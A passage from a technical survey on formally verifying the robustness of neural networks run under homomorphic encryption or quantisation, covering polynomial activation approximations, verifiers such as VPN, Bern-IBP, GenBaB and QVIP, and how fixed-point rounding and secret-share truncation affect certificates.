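For the same activation function, networks with sampled ranges had clearly smaller errors on the test data than networks with proven ranges, which are wider. But from degree 40 at the latest, a GELU network with proven ranges matched or outperformed a ReLU network with sampled ranges. A designer who can choose the activation function can therefore rule out overflow without a larger typical error than a conventional ReLU design has.

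### Why smooth activations help

Polynomials are slow to converge to the ReLU because it has a corner at zero. On a fixed interval, the smallest possible error of a degree-n polynomial shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, so halving the error means doubling the degree. If σ has ν derivatives with suitably limited variation, the error shrinks like 1/n^ν, which is faster for larger ν and is called algebraic convergence.

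The GELU is analytic, which means that a power series describes it around every point. For analytic functions on [−1, 1], Kern and colleagues quote the bound

error ≤ 4·M·ρ^(−n) / (ρ − 1).

Here ρ > 1 describes the size of an ellipse around the interval in the complex plane. The function is analytic inside this ellipse, and M is its largest absolute value there. The error converges geometrically, shrinking by a factor of ρ with each additional degree.

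How fast this happens depends on the width of the interval. The SiLU, z/(1 + e^(−z)), is smooth on the real line but singular at πi and −πi. Applying the bound on [−r, r] requires rescaling the interval to [−1, 1], which moves these points to ±πi/r. For r = 3, ρ can be almost 2.5, and raising the degree by about 8 reduces the bound by a factor of 1,000. For r = 30, the singular points are so close to the interval that ρ is at most 1.11, and the same reduction requires raising the degree by about 66. The GELU has no singular points, so ρ can be arbitrarily large, but M grows quickly for wide intervals, which has a similar effect.

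The verified errors of the two CIFAR-10 classifiers follow this pattern. When the degree n increased by a factor of 2.08, from 119 to 247, the verified error of the ReLU versions fell by a factor of 2.09 in both networks, almost exactly as expected if the error scales as 1/n. For the GELU versions, the error fell by a factor of 29 in the smaller network, from 26.98 to 0.93. In the larger network, whose proven ranges are presumably wider, it fell by a factor of only 4.6, from 85.58 to 18.64.

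To benefit from this, a designer has to train the network with GELUs. Doing so seems to lose little accuracy. The MNIST classifiers with four hidden layers reached 98.93% with GELUs and 98.64% with ReLUs. However, a company that already has a trained ReLU network would have to train a new one.

### Which certificates could transfer

The table compares the verified errors of Kern and colleagues' classifiers with the range of their outputs on the corresponding dataset. The polynomials have degree 27 for credit risk, 119 for digits and 247 for photographs. The last column is twice the verified error, which is the margin that a certificate for the original network must guarantee to transfer to the polynomial network.

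| Network | Activation | Outputs on the dataset | Verified error per output | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | ReLU | −5.3 to 3.6 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Credit risk | GELU | −4.5 to 2.9 | 0.0000038 | 0.0000075 |
| Digits, four hidden layers | ReLU | −32.0 to 19.7 | 2.93 | 5.86 |
| Digits, four hidden layers | GELU | −18.9 to 25.0 | 0.000308 | 0.000616 |
| Digits, six hidden layers | ReLU | −39.4 to 25.2 | 9.34 | 18.68 |
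| Digits, six hidden layers | GELU | −40.3 to 16.7 | 0.046 | 0.092 |
| Photographs, smaller network | ReLU | −16.2 to 14.7 | 49.08 | 98.16 |
| Photographs, smaller network | GELU | −13.9 to 17.2 | 0.93 | 1.86 |
| Photographs, larger network | ReLU | −13.3 to 16.4 | 111.40 | 222.80 |
| Photographs, larger network | GELU | −14.7 to 20.3 | 18.64 | 37.28 |

Almost any certificate would transfer for the GELU networks that classify digits or credit applications, because a verifier that can prove a positive margin will usually prove one larger than 0.1. The smaller GELU network for photographs needs a margin of 1.86, which is plausible for images it classifies confidently.

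No margin on the dataset can exceed the distance between the lowest and the highest output. For the larger GELU network this distance is 35.0, less than the required margin of 37.28, so no certificate around those images can transfer. The same is true of both ReLU networks for photographs, where the shortfall is much larger. The output range does not rule out transfer for the ReLU networks for digits. The one with four layers needs a guaranteed margin of 5.86 when the outputs span 51.7, and the one with six layers needs 18.68 when they span 64.6. Kern and colleagues do not report the margins of individual images, so the number of certificates that would transfer is unknown.

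These figures can also be expressed in terms of softmax confidence. Teuber and colleagues prove that if a network assigns a class a confidence of at least c, with c at least one half, then that class's logit exceeds every other class's by at least ln(c/(1 − c)). The polynomial network must therefore make the same decision as the original on any input, anywhere in the input space, that the original classifies with enough confidence. The required confidence for the digit classifier with four hidden layers is about 99.7% with ReLUs and barely more than 50% with GELUs. For the smaller GELU network for photographs, it is about 87%. Manino notes that the method also yields certified bounds on accuracy. One way to obtain them is to count the test images that the original network classifies correctly with a margin above 2E.

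The measured cryptographic error is negligible in the classifiers. The verified approximation error is at least about 3,000 times larger in the five GELU classifiers, and the gap is wider still in the ReLU classifiers. In the GELU model for electricity demand, however, the verified approximation error is 3.6 × 10^−7, while encryption caused errors of around 10^−6. Improving polynomials that are already this accurate is pointless unless the encryption also becomes more precise. These comparisons slightly favour encryption, because the approximation error is a proven upper bound while the cryptographic error was only measured.

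The verified error can also be far larger than the errors that occur in practice. The larger ReLU network for photographs has a verified error of 111.40 at degree 247, but its polynomial version classifies 76.31% of the test images correctly, compared with 76.30% for the original. Errors near 111 on ordinary images would have ruined the polynomial version's accuracy. A lower verified error also does not reliably mean a smaller loss of accuracy. At degree 119, the ReLU version has a verified error of 232.48 and loses 4 percentage points of accuracy, while the GELU version has a verified error of 85.58 and loses 12.

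In other networks, a poor bound accompanies an actual loss of accuracy. One of the database models produces outputs between 0 and 1. With ReLUs, its verified error is 0.089, and replacing them with polynomials increased its average prediction error about tenfold, from 0.00046 to 0.0048. With GELUs, its verified error is 0.0000018, and the replacement did not measurably change the average prediction error.

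### Bounds for a single ball

All the verified errors above cover the whole input space, including images that look like random noise. A local certificate only requires bounding the difference within one small ball, and this bound could be considerably tighter. That is an inference, since Kern and colleagues do not report local bounds, but there are good reasons to expect it.

In a small ball, the pre-activations vary less, so more ReLUs are stable (always on or always off) and the slope of a GELU varies less. Each activation therefore adds less slack to the difference. LiGAR's experiments provide some indirect evidence. When the balls around its 1,000 images were larger, LiGAR had to allot smaller errors to keep the output within the same budget. The number of stable ReLUs also fell, from 568 of 1,536 across the images themselves to 324 with a radius of 0.001 around each image, 24 with a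 radius of 0.01, and none with a radius of 0.1.

The polynomials' own errors would shrink less, because the error of a best-fit polynomial reaches its maximum size at several points spread across the whole interval, and even a narrow range of pre-activations may contain one of them. In the running example, reducing the radius from 0.2 to 0.05 confines the pre-activations to [0.5, 0.7] and [−0.3, −0.1]. The first range still contains a point where the error of p is −1/16. But the errors of the two neurons can no longer take opposite extreme values, so the bound on the difference in margin falls from 0.125 to 0.08.

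A verifier could also be more precise at any radius by bounding the margin's difference directly instead of using 2E. The transfer condition allows for the correct logit to fall by E while a rival rises by E, although both logits depend on the same hidden neurons. If a neuron's error enters one logit with a weight of 1.0 and the other with a weight of 0.8, it can shift the margin by only 0.2 times its size. A zonotope for the difference between the networks already contains this information, so the verifier could get the direct bound by subtracting the two logits' expressions.

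A designer who bounds the difference separately in each ball can no longer reuse one bound for every certificate.

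## Verifying a polynomial network directly

A verifier that analyses the polynomial network itself does not need to know how far that network is from the original. In the running example, replacing both ReLUs with p turns the margin into

p(x1 + x2) − p(x1 − x2) = x2 + 2·x1·x2 = x2·(1 + 2·x1).

Both coordinates are nonnegative in the box of radius 0.2, so the margin increases with each. Its exact minimum is 0.20, at the corner (0, 0.2). Because this minimum is positive, the polynomial network is robust throughout the box. Transferring the linear bound of 0.10 could not prove this.

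Direct verification also works at larger radii. The product is positive wherever x2 > 0 and x1 > −1/2, so the polynomial network is robust at every radius below 0.4. Transferring certificates from the original network worked only up to 0.2. The original network is itself robust only below 0.3, so it has no certificate to transfer at a radius of 0.35.

### How nested polynomials raise the degree

Expanding the margin into one formula works here because the network has only one hidden layer. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, note that s hidden layers with activations of degree d produce a polynomial of degree d^s in the inputs. The digit classifier that Kern and colleagues encrypted has four hidden layers and degree-119 activations, so its polynomial has a degree of about 200 million in 784 variables.

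Alexandr and colleagues use algebraic geometry to study exact verification. They look for the point nearest to x0 where the margin is zero, using Euclidean distance instead of l-infinity distance. Every candidate for this point is a solution to a system of polynomial equations. To find all the solutions, they use homotopy continuation, which starts with a simpler system whose solutions are known, gradually changes it into the original system, and tracks the solutions as they move. In the running example, the margin is zero on two lines, x2 = 0 and x1 = −1/2. Their nearest points are 0.4 and 0.7 away from x0, so the exact Euclidean radius is 0.4.

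The number of solutions, including complex ones, measures how hard the problem is. With one hidden layer of quadratic activations and typical weights, there are only 2m, where m is the number of inputs or hidden neurons, whichever is smaller. But for two quadratic layers at least as wide as a 784-pixel input, Alexandr and colleagues' formula gives more than 10^374. The deep networks they computed this number for have three to five inputs.

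Larger networks therefore require bounds, and the simplest ones fail as they did for the ReLU. In the running example, p maps the first neuron's range [0.2, 1.0] to [0.1825, 1.0625] and the second's range [−0.6, 0.2] to [−0.0625, 0.1825]. Subtracting the second neuron's upper limit from the first's lower limit gives a lower bound of zero on the margin, which is not enough for a certificate. Plain interval arithmetic gives a looser bound because it evaluates z²/2 and z/2 separately, as if z could have a different value in each term. This raises the second neuron's upper limit to 0.3425 and lowers the margin's lower bound to −0.16.

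### Convex underestimators

Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, developed VPN, the first verifier for a class of polynomial networks. It treats the margin as a function g of the whole input and constructs a convex function below it. Any local minimum of a convex function is also its global minimum, so gradient descent can find it, and the result is a lower bound on the margin. For a box with limits l_i and u_i, the convex function is

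g_α(x) = g(x) + α·Σ (x_i − l_i)·(x_i − u_i).

Inside the box, each product is zero or negative, so g_α never exceeds g. The added term curves upwards, and a large enough α outweighs any downward curvature in g. If the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of g, is −λ anywhere in the box, then α = λ/2 is enough.

In the running example, the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and −2 everywhere, so α = 1 and

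g_α(x) = x2 + 2·x1·x2 + x1·(x1 − 0.4) + (x2 − 0.2)·(x2 − 0.6).

The minimum of this function over the box is 0.20, at (0, 0.2). The bound is exact because the added term is zero at the corners. At the centre, g_α is 0.08 below g.

For a real network, VPN computes intervals for the entries of the Hessian and derives a safe α from them. An image in the STL10 dataset has 27,648 input values, so the Hessian has about 764 million entries. VPN never stores this matrix because it only needs the matrix's products with vectors, which it can compute layer by layer.

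VPN also runs gradient descent on g itself to look for a counterexample. If it finds none and the lower bound is not positive, it halves the widest input interval and repeats the process on both parts. Abad Rocamora and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to the true minimum, so the process eventually settles any case in which the minimum margin is not exactly zero, though it may never remove the approximation completely. Gradient descent approaches the minimum of g_α from above, so a strictly sound proof would need an allowance for stopping early.

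On a second-degree network with 16 hidden units, VPN reached the same verdict as the commercial solver Gurobi on all 460 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images at radius 1/255. It took about 1 second on average, while Gurobi took 250. On fourth-degree convolutional networks, VPN averaged 275 seconds per image at the same radius and certified 45.5% of the images. A zonotope method certified 19.5% in about 2 seconds per image, and interval bounds certified none.

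The method works best at small radii. In a ball with n coordinates, g_α can fall below g by up to α·n·ε², so doubling the radius quadruples the possible gap even with the same α. Halving one pixel's interval barely narrows this gap when thousands of other intervals are equally wide. At radius 2/255, VPN certified 16.5% of the images, although attacks failed on 30.5%.

### Bernstein form

Another approach is to write each activation in a form that bounds its range. On an interval [l, u], any polynomial of degree n is a weighted average of n + 1 numbers, its Bernstein coefficients. The weights depend on z but are never negative and add up to 1, so the polynomial stays between the smallest and largest coefficients.

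On [−0.6, 0.2], the coefficients of p are −0.0575, −0.0975 and 0.1825. The first and last are the values of p at the endpoints. The smallest coefficient, −0.0975, is a valid lower limit on p but is below the true minimum of −0.0625. Halving the interval tightens this limit. Averaging neighbouring coefficients gives −0.0775 and 0.0425, and averaging those gives −0.0175, the value of p at the midpoint. The left half then has the coefficients −0.0575, −0.0775 and −0.0175, and the lower limit rises to −0.0775.

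In *DeepBern-Nets*, Khedr and Shoukry (2024) train networks whose activations are polynomials in this form, with trainable coefficients. During training, they propagate the range of all allowed inputs through the network and store an interval for each neuron. In exact arithmetic, no allowed input can then push a pre-activation outside its interval. To verify a ball around one image, their method, Bern-IBP, propagates that smaller box, computes each activation's coefficients on the resulting interval, and passes the smallest and largest coefficients to the next layer as bounds.

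Bern-IBP handled networks with up to 1.2 million parameters in 1.4 to 4.5 seconds per test. Ordinary interval propagation certified nothing on the same networks. The table compares Bern-IBP's CIFAR-10 results with VPN's. The last column gives the share of images on which attacks failed, and no sound verifier can certify a larger share.

| Network | Radius | Accuracy | Certified | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
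| VPN, degree 2 | 1/255 | 63.5% | 44.4% | 44.6% |
| VPN, degree 2 | 2/255 | 63.5% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| VPN, degree 4 | 1/255 | 62.6% | 45.5% | 46.7% |
| VPN, degree 4 | 2/255 | 62.6% | 16.5% | 30.5% |
| Bern-IBP, activations of degree 4 | 1/255 | 54.7% | 28.6% | 42.9% |
| Bern-IBP, activations of degree 4 | 2/255 | 54.7% | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Bern-IBP, activations of degree 6 | 1/255 | 46.8% | 27.7% | 33.5% |
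| Bern-IBP, activations of degree 6 | 2/255 | 46.8% | 33.5% | 35.8% |

In the last two rows, both the certified share and the upper limit rise with the radius. A single network cannot become more robust as the radius grows, so Khedr and Shoukry presumably trained a separate network for each radius.

Bern-IBP passes only intervals between layers, so it loses the relationships between neurons. In the running example, it gives a bound of zero, which could not certify the network. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) recovers some of these relationships by using the coefficients to place two parallel lines around each activation. For the neuron x1 + x2, the coefficients are 0.1825, 0.4625 and 1.0625, at z = 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The line through the outer points has a slope of 1.1. Lowering it until no coefficient is below it gives 1.1·z − 0.1975. The chord above the other neuron is 0.3·z + 0.1225,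 and together these lines give a lower bound of −0.04 on the margin. Halving the first neuron's interval raises its lower line to 1.1·z − 0.1175 and the bound to 0.04, which certifies the network.

Bernstein polynomials can also help verify ordinary networks. *BERN-NN* (2022) uses them to bound the ReLU, but its certificate covers the ReLU network, not a polynomial replacement.

### Better lines and better splits

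The bound of 0.04 is low partly because the lower line has the wrong slope. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) presents SLiR, which lets the verifier choose any slope k and then shifts the line until it is valid. For a lower line under an activation σ, the offset is the minimum of σ(z) − k·z over the interval. The minimum occurs either at an end of the interval or where the slope of σ equals k. For p, that point is z = k − 1/2. If there is no simple formula, SLiR encloses σ between piecewise linear functions once and uses those instead. Gradient descent can then adjust the slopes without making the bound unsound. In the running example, changing the slope from 1.1 to 0.7 raises the margin bound from 0.04 to 0.12.

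The remaining gap of 0.08 comes from the chord above the second neuron, and closing it requires a split. Unlike the ReLU, p has no corner that determines where to split. Splitting the second neuron at zero raises the bound to 0.16. Splitting it at −0.2, the middle of its range, raises the bound to the exact minimum of 0.20.

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GenBaB, which automates this choice and is now part of α,β-CROWN. Before verification, GenBaB computes a table of the splitting points that leave the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines, covering many possible intervals. For a quadratic the best point is always the midpoint, but for other functions it can be elsewhere. To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB estimates how much each split would improve the final bound, reusing linear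 bounds from the initial verification.

Shi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 networks at radius 1/255, with a limit of 300 seconds per instance. They first removed the images that plain linear bounds could certify and those that attacks could break. With four layers of 100 GELU neurons, branching raised the number of certified instances from 44 to 82 out of 100. With 500 neurons per layer, the number rose from 27 to 39. With sine activations, which curve more, it rose from 4 to 60 in the smaller network.

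GenBaB also supports squares and products, so in principle it can handle any polynomial activation. But breaking a function into elementary steps can make the bounds very loose. α-CROWN, which breaks up Mish (a smooth activation similar to the GELU) in this way, certified 6 of 100 MNIST images at radius 8/255 on a convolutional network with three hidden layers. SLiR, which treats Mish as a single function, certified 66 on the same network in less than half the time. A polynomial of degree 119, built from dozens of multiplications, would probably also benefit from being treated as a single function.

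### Which of these networks resemble encrypted ones

VPN's networks differ most from those in private inference because they have no activation functions. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's values elementwise by a new linear function of the original input, then adds the previous values to the result. Adding a layer therefore raises the polynomial's degree by one, whereas adding a layer of degree-d activations multiplies it by d. CKKS could run these networks without approximating anything, but VPN's results provide little evidence about the activation-based designs common in private inference. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that convex underestimation could work for any twice-differentiable network, but their efficient calculation of α relies on the multiplicative structure. They also acknowledge that VPN does not scale to high degrees.

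DeepBern-Nets are much closer to private networks trained with quadratic activations, such as CryptoNets. The activations in DeepBern-Nets have degrees from 2 to 6, and any polynomial activation has a Bernstein form on a given interval. Khedr and Shoukry did not test DeepBern-Nets under encryption.

Converted networks are harder to verify. Kern and colleagues' encrypted classifiers use activations of degree 27 to 247, and none of the experiments above includes degrees this high. Bernstein bounds can become loose as the degree rises. For example, 8z⁴ − 8z² + 1 stays between −1 and 1 on [−1, 1], but its Bernstein coefficients range from −7 to about 11.7. Subdividing the interval can tighten the bounds, but each subdivision takes a number of operations proportional to the square of the degree. Line-based methods such as SLiR look more promising because they depend on the activation's shape,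 which is almost the same as that of the ReLU or GELU when the fit is good.

### Allowing for encryption noise

A direct certificate does not account for cryptographic error, so the verifier must still prove a margin more than twice the largest value of this error in any logit. In the running example, the exact margin of 0.20 allows an error of just under 0.1 in each logit, and the first successful linear bound, 0.04, allows just under 0.02. Both tolerances are far above the errors Kern and colleagues measured in their classifiers, but those measurements do not prove an upper bound on the error.

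Noise inside the network can also matter when values leave their intended range. In the running example, at a radius of 0.35, x1 + x2 can reach 1.3, which is outside the interval on which p approximates the ReLU. The direct certificate is still valid because it only requires the polynomial margin to be positive. In a deeper network, however, out-of-range values can magnify the noise or cause a plaintext overflow, and the decrypted decision may then be wrong even though the polynomial network's decision is correct. The verifier already computes limits for every pre-activation, so it can check them against the capacity of the ciphertext and use them to bound the noise.

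## Verifying networks that run on integers and fixed-point numbers

CKKS computes on approximate real numbers, but BFV, BGV, TFHE and secret sharing compute on integers. Secret-sharing protocols usually work modulo 2^k, because processor arithmetic wraps around at a power of two. A trained network has real-valued weights and activations, so a designer must first quantise it, converting these values to integers of limited size. Using fewer bits reduces the resources the private computation needs. In TFHE, for example, each extra bit of input doubles the size of a lookup table.

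Quantisation is also common outside cryptography because it saves memory and power. Tesla's Autopilot hardware runs 8-bit networks, as Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) note in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*. Research on verifying quantised networks is mostly aimed at such devices. Its results apply to private inference only if the protocol rounds the way the verifier assumes.

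### From real numbers to integers

A fixed-point format with F fractional bits stores a real number by multiplying it by 2^F and rounding the result to the nearest integer. The step between neighboring values is 2^(−F). The total number of bits limits the range, and clipping replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end. A signed format with four bits, two of them fractional, has a step of 0.25 and stores integers from −8 to 7. In this format, 1.2 is stored as 5, which represents 1.25. Multiplying 3 by 4 gives 12, which is out of range, so 3 is stored as 7, which represents 1.75.

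Multiplying two fixed-point numbers with the same number of fractional bits doubles that number. In units of 1/4, 1.25 and 0.75 are stored as 5 and 3. Their product is 15 in units of 1/16, or 0.9375. Converting it back to units of 1/4 means dividing 15 by four, which gives 3.75. Truncation reduces this to 3, or 0.75, while rounding to the nearest integer gives 4, or 1.0.

A neuron in a quantised network combines these operations. With bars marking integers, it computes

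ȳ = clip( round( 2^(−F)·(w̄1·x̄1 + w̄2·x̄2 + …) + b̄ ), 0, M ),

where M is the largest output the format allows. The lower limit of zero does the work of the ReLU.

Rounding details matter to a verifier that aims to be exact. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) defines truncation as rounding towards zero but encodes it as an arithmetic shift, which rounds down. Both methods give the same result for positive numbers, but rounding towards zero turns −0.5 into 0, while rounding down turns it into −1.

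BFV and BGV cannot truncate efficiently, so designers often let the scale grow. Squaring 0.60, stored as 60 hundredths, gives 3,600 ten-thousandths, and squaring again gives 12,960,000 units of 10^(−8). As long as no value exceeds the range that the modulus t allows, a network with squared activations computes exactly the same function as the polynomial network with the rounded weights and inputs. A verifier can therefore use the methods for polynomial networks and check the ranges separately. In TFHE, a single lookup table can truncate, clip and apply the activation function.

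### Truncating a number that neither party can see

Truncation is awkward under secret sharing, because dropping digits from two shares is not the same as dropping them from their sum. In the running example, the client and the server held the shares 871 and 189 of x1 + x2 = 0.60, which they stored as 60 modulo 1,000. Suppose they want to multiply this sum by a public weight of 0.5, stored as 5 tenths. Each party multiplies its share by 5. Modulo 1,000, this gives 355 and 945, which add up to 300, or 0.300 in thousandths. To get back to hundredths, the parties need shares of 30. If each party drops the last digit of its share, they get 35 and 94, which add up to 129 instead of 30.

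The result is wrong because the shares add up to 1,300, and dropping their last digits turns the surplus of 1,000 into a surplus of 100. A common remedy needs no communication. The client drops its last digit as before and gets 35. The server subtracts its share from 1,000 to get 55, then drops the last digit to get 5. It subtracts that from 1,000 to get 995. The new shares add up to 1,030, which is 30 modulo 1,000.

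This method can be off by one unit. If the shared number is 305, the exact quotient is 30.5, and the parties get 30 or 31 depending on the last digit of the client's random share. Occasionally the error is far larger. If the shares of 300 are 100 and 200, they do not wrap around, so there is no surplus to correct. The client gets 10 and the server gets 920, which together represent −70, so 0.30 becomes −0.70. This happens whenever the client's share is below 300, which is 30% of the time with such a small modulus.

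Real systems use a much larger one. With k = 64 and values below 2^32, the chance of a large error is below 2^(−32), or about one in four billion, per truncation. For a query that takes a million truncations, the chance of at least one large error is still below one in 4,000. Other protocols avoid both errors but need extra communication.

### How rounding breaks a certificate

In the running example, suppose the client rounds each input to the nearest multiple of the step, 0.25, before the network runs. Then x1 becomes 0, 0.25 or 0.5, and x2 becomes 0.25 or 0.5, so the box shrinks to six points. The smallest margin among them is 0.25, at (0, 0.25), so the quantised network is robust, with a larger margin than the original's 0.20.

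With a step of 0.5, every x2 below 0.25 rounds to zero. Both neurons then compute the same value, so the margin is zero. The certificate for the original network was correct, but the quantised network cannot distinguish the two classes on an eighth of the box.

Finer steps do not improve the margin steadily. It always equals the rounded value of 0.2, the lowest x2 in the box.

| Fractional bits | Step | Smallest margin |
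|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | 0.1875 |
| 6 | 0.015625 | 0.203 |

A rule requiring a margin of at least 0.19 would hold with two or three fractional bits, fail with four or five, and hold again with six.

Giacobbe and colleagues show that adding fractional bits can make a network gain or lose robustness. Their example network has one input, four hidden neurons and two outputs. One fractional bit stores every weight exactly, so the versions differ only in how they truncate intermediate results. The network is robust within a radius of 1 around the input 1.5 with one or three fractional bits, but not with two. It is robust within a radius of 2 around the input 4.5 only with two fractional bits.

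They then measured how often this matters on a handwritten-digit classifier with 96 hidden neurons, which they trained with real-valued weights and quantised afterwards. They compared exact verdicts for the original and quantised versions on 244 test images, using radii of one or two pixel steps.

| Total bits | Accuracy | Robust | Original robust, quantised version not | Original not robust, quantised version robust |
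|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The 25% in the first row overstates the effect on robustness. The original network classified 94.7% of the images correctly and the 6-bit version only 73.4%, so most of these failures are probably images that the quantised network gets wrong even without a perturbation. At 9 and 10 bits, the original's certificate is wrong for the quantised network on only one image out of 244, but that is enough to make it unsound for that network.

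Counterexamples do not always carry over to the quantised network either. At 10 bits, 20% of the attacks found on the original network failed on the quantised one, although other attacks on the same images succeeded. At 7 bits, a gradient-based attack run directly on the quantised network missed about a tenth of the vulnerable images.

Even ordinary floating-point arithmetic can cause this problem. Henzinger and colleagues cite work by Jia and Rinard, who fooled the floating-point implementation of a network after a verifier had proved its real-valued version robust. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) deals with this setting, where the errors are many orders of magnitude smaller than those of an 8-bit network.

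A certificate can transfer if the margin exceeds the largest possible rounding effect. In the running example, rounding to a step s moves each coordinate by at most s/2 and the margin by at most s. The exact margin of 0.20 therefore guarantees robustness for any step below 0.2, and the linear bound of 0.10 guarantees it for any step below 0.1. Neither is large enough for the step of 0.25, although the network is robust there. A precise answer at low precision therefore requires analysing the integer arithmetic directly.

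### Searching for a counterexample bit by bit

Giacobbe and colleagues built the first complete verifier for networks quantised to several bits. It uses an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a logical formula or proves that none exist. The variables are bit-vectors, strings of bits on which the solver performs addition, multiplication and shifts as a processor would. The formula is satisfied when the input lies in the ball, every neuron follows the integer formula above, and the network outputs a rival class. The solver therefore either finds an adversarial input or proves that none exists, and this proof serves as a certificate.

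Most of the formula consists of long sums. Multiplying two B-bit numbers gives up to 2B bits, and adding k such products requires about log2 k more, so the encoding reserves 2B + log2 k bits to rule out overflow. Giacobbe and colleagues split each sum into halves, split those again, and so on, instead of adding the products one after another as a chip does. The result is the same, but on the 6-bit classifier the solver Boolector's median time per image fell from 3 hours 25 minutes to 18 minutes. Each additional bit roughly doubled the time, which reached almost 9 hours at 10 bits. Three other solvers failed even at 6 bits.

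Henzinger and colleagues made this practical for small networks by simplifying the formula first. If interval propagation shows that a neuron never reaches its upper limit, for instance, the formula can leave out that case of the clipping function. The intervals also show how many bits each variable needs. A third simplification is to reuse the results of multiplications, since shifting 3x left by one bit gives 6x.

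With these changes, the median time for a 6-bit digit classifier fell from 2,798 seconds to 5, counting only the images that each version settled. Nearly all of the gain came from simplifying the clipping function. The verifier settled 318 of 391 cases with all the changes, but only 88 without that one. Leaving out either of the other two simplifications reduced the 318 by at most three.

### Whether integers make the problem harder

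Henzinger and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason why these tools are slow. They proved that verifying a quantised network is PSPACE-hard if the property is a formula about individual output bits and the bit widths are written in binary. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains NP, and most theorists believe it is larger.

The proof relies on very wide numbers. A bit width written with only 21 binary digits can exceed a million, so a short problem statement can describe neurons that each hold an entire truth table, one row per bit. A formula over those bits can then decide whether a logical statement with alternating "for all" and "there exists" quantifiers is true, which is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

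*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) reports that verification is NP-complete when the network is already in its integer format, even for properties about individual bits. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it. Verification is also NP-complete when a real-valued network and a bit width are given separately, as long as the property consists of linear constraints. It becomes PSPACE-hard only when the width is given separately and the property is about individual bits, a case that does not include local robustness, according to the paper.

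Local robustness needs only linear constraints. The box bounds each input coordinate, and a counterexample requires another class's logit to be at least as high as the correct class's. Verifying a quantised network is therefore in the same complexity class as verifying a ReLU network over the real numbers. Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantised networks are feasible without asymptotic overhead. Performance can still differ greatly in practice, but this result removes the argument that the early tools were slow because of the problem itself.

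### Rounding as integer linear constraints

Changing the solver brought the next large gain. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) translates the network into an integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

Rounding and clipping together form a staircase, which is flat between jumps. QVIP gives each stair a variable that is 1 if the neuron is on it and 0 otherwise. Suppose a neuron can output 0, 1 or 2, and its value before rounding is z. With the variables v0, v1 and v2, the constraints are

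v0 + v1 + v2 = 1,
ȳ = 0·v0 + 1·v1 + 2·v2,
z < 0.5·v0 + 1.5·v1 + K·v2,
z ≥ −K·v0 + 0.5·v1 + 1.5·v2,

where K is a very large number. If z = 1.2, setting v0 to 1 would require z < 0.5, and setting v2 to 1 would require z ≥ 1.5. Only v1 = 1 is possible, so ȳ = 1. The large constant lets the outermost stairs extend without limit, which takes care of the clipping.

Each neuron needs four constraints, but a 6-bit neuron has 64 stairs. Interval propagation again helps by removing stairs that no input in the ball can reach, leaving nine in one example from Zhang and colleagues. The encoding works for any staircase function, so it could also represent TFHE's lookup tables.

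The next table compares each method's results on the same digit images and a 6-bit network. Radii are in pixel steps. The first two columns come from Henzinger and colleagues' experiment, and the third comes from a later experiment with a limit of two hours per image.

| Radius | Original bit-vector encoding | Simplified bit-vector encoding | QVIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% | 100% |
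| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% | 100% |

QVIP was about two orders of magnitude faster than the simplified bit-vector encoding on cases that both methods could settle, but it is not fast on every network. On a 6-bit network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, QVIP running on a single processor thread settled 98% of the cases at radius 1 but only 20% at radius 4, where the bit-vector encoding settled none.

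Verification took longer with more bits in Giacobbe and colleagues' experiments, but not with QVIP. At a radius of 10 pixel steps, QVIP settled 10% of the cases for the 6-bit version of that two-layer network and all of them for the 8-bit version, in 3 seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues observe that cases are hardest when the radius is close to the largest one at which the network is robust. Robustness is easier to prove well below that radius, and counterexamples are easier to find well above it. The 8-bit network was more robust, so a radius of 10 was probably still well below its limit.

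QVIP can also search for that largest radius. Quantised inputs differ by whole steps, so the radius is an integer and a binary search finds it exactly. The search tests radius 1, moves up in jumps of 10 until the network fails the robustness check, and then keeps halving the remaining interval. In the running example with a step of 0.25, the input x0 becomes (1, 2) in steps. The smallest margin at radius 1 is one step, but at radius 2, x2 can reach zero and the classes tie, so the maximum radius is 1. For two digit classifiers, QVIP found the maximum for 68 and 59 of 100 images within two hours each.

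These networks are tiny compared with those that ordinary verification handles. Zhang and colleagues report results for up to 894 neurons, but 784 of those are input pixels. Giacobbe and colleagues also tried a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons and proved 99% of the tested images robust at 6 bits, but every case timed out at 7 bits or more. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) reports that exact methods still scale poorly.

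### Bounding the quantisation error

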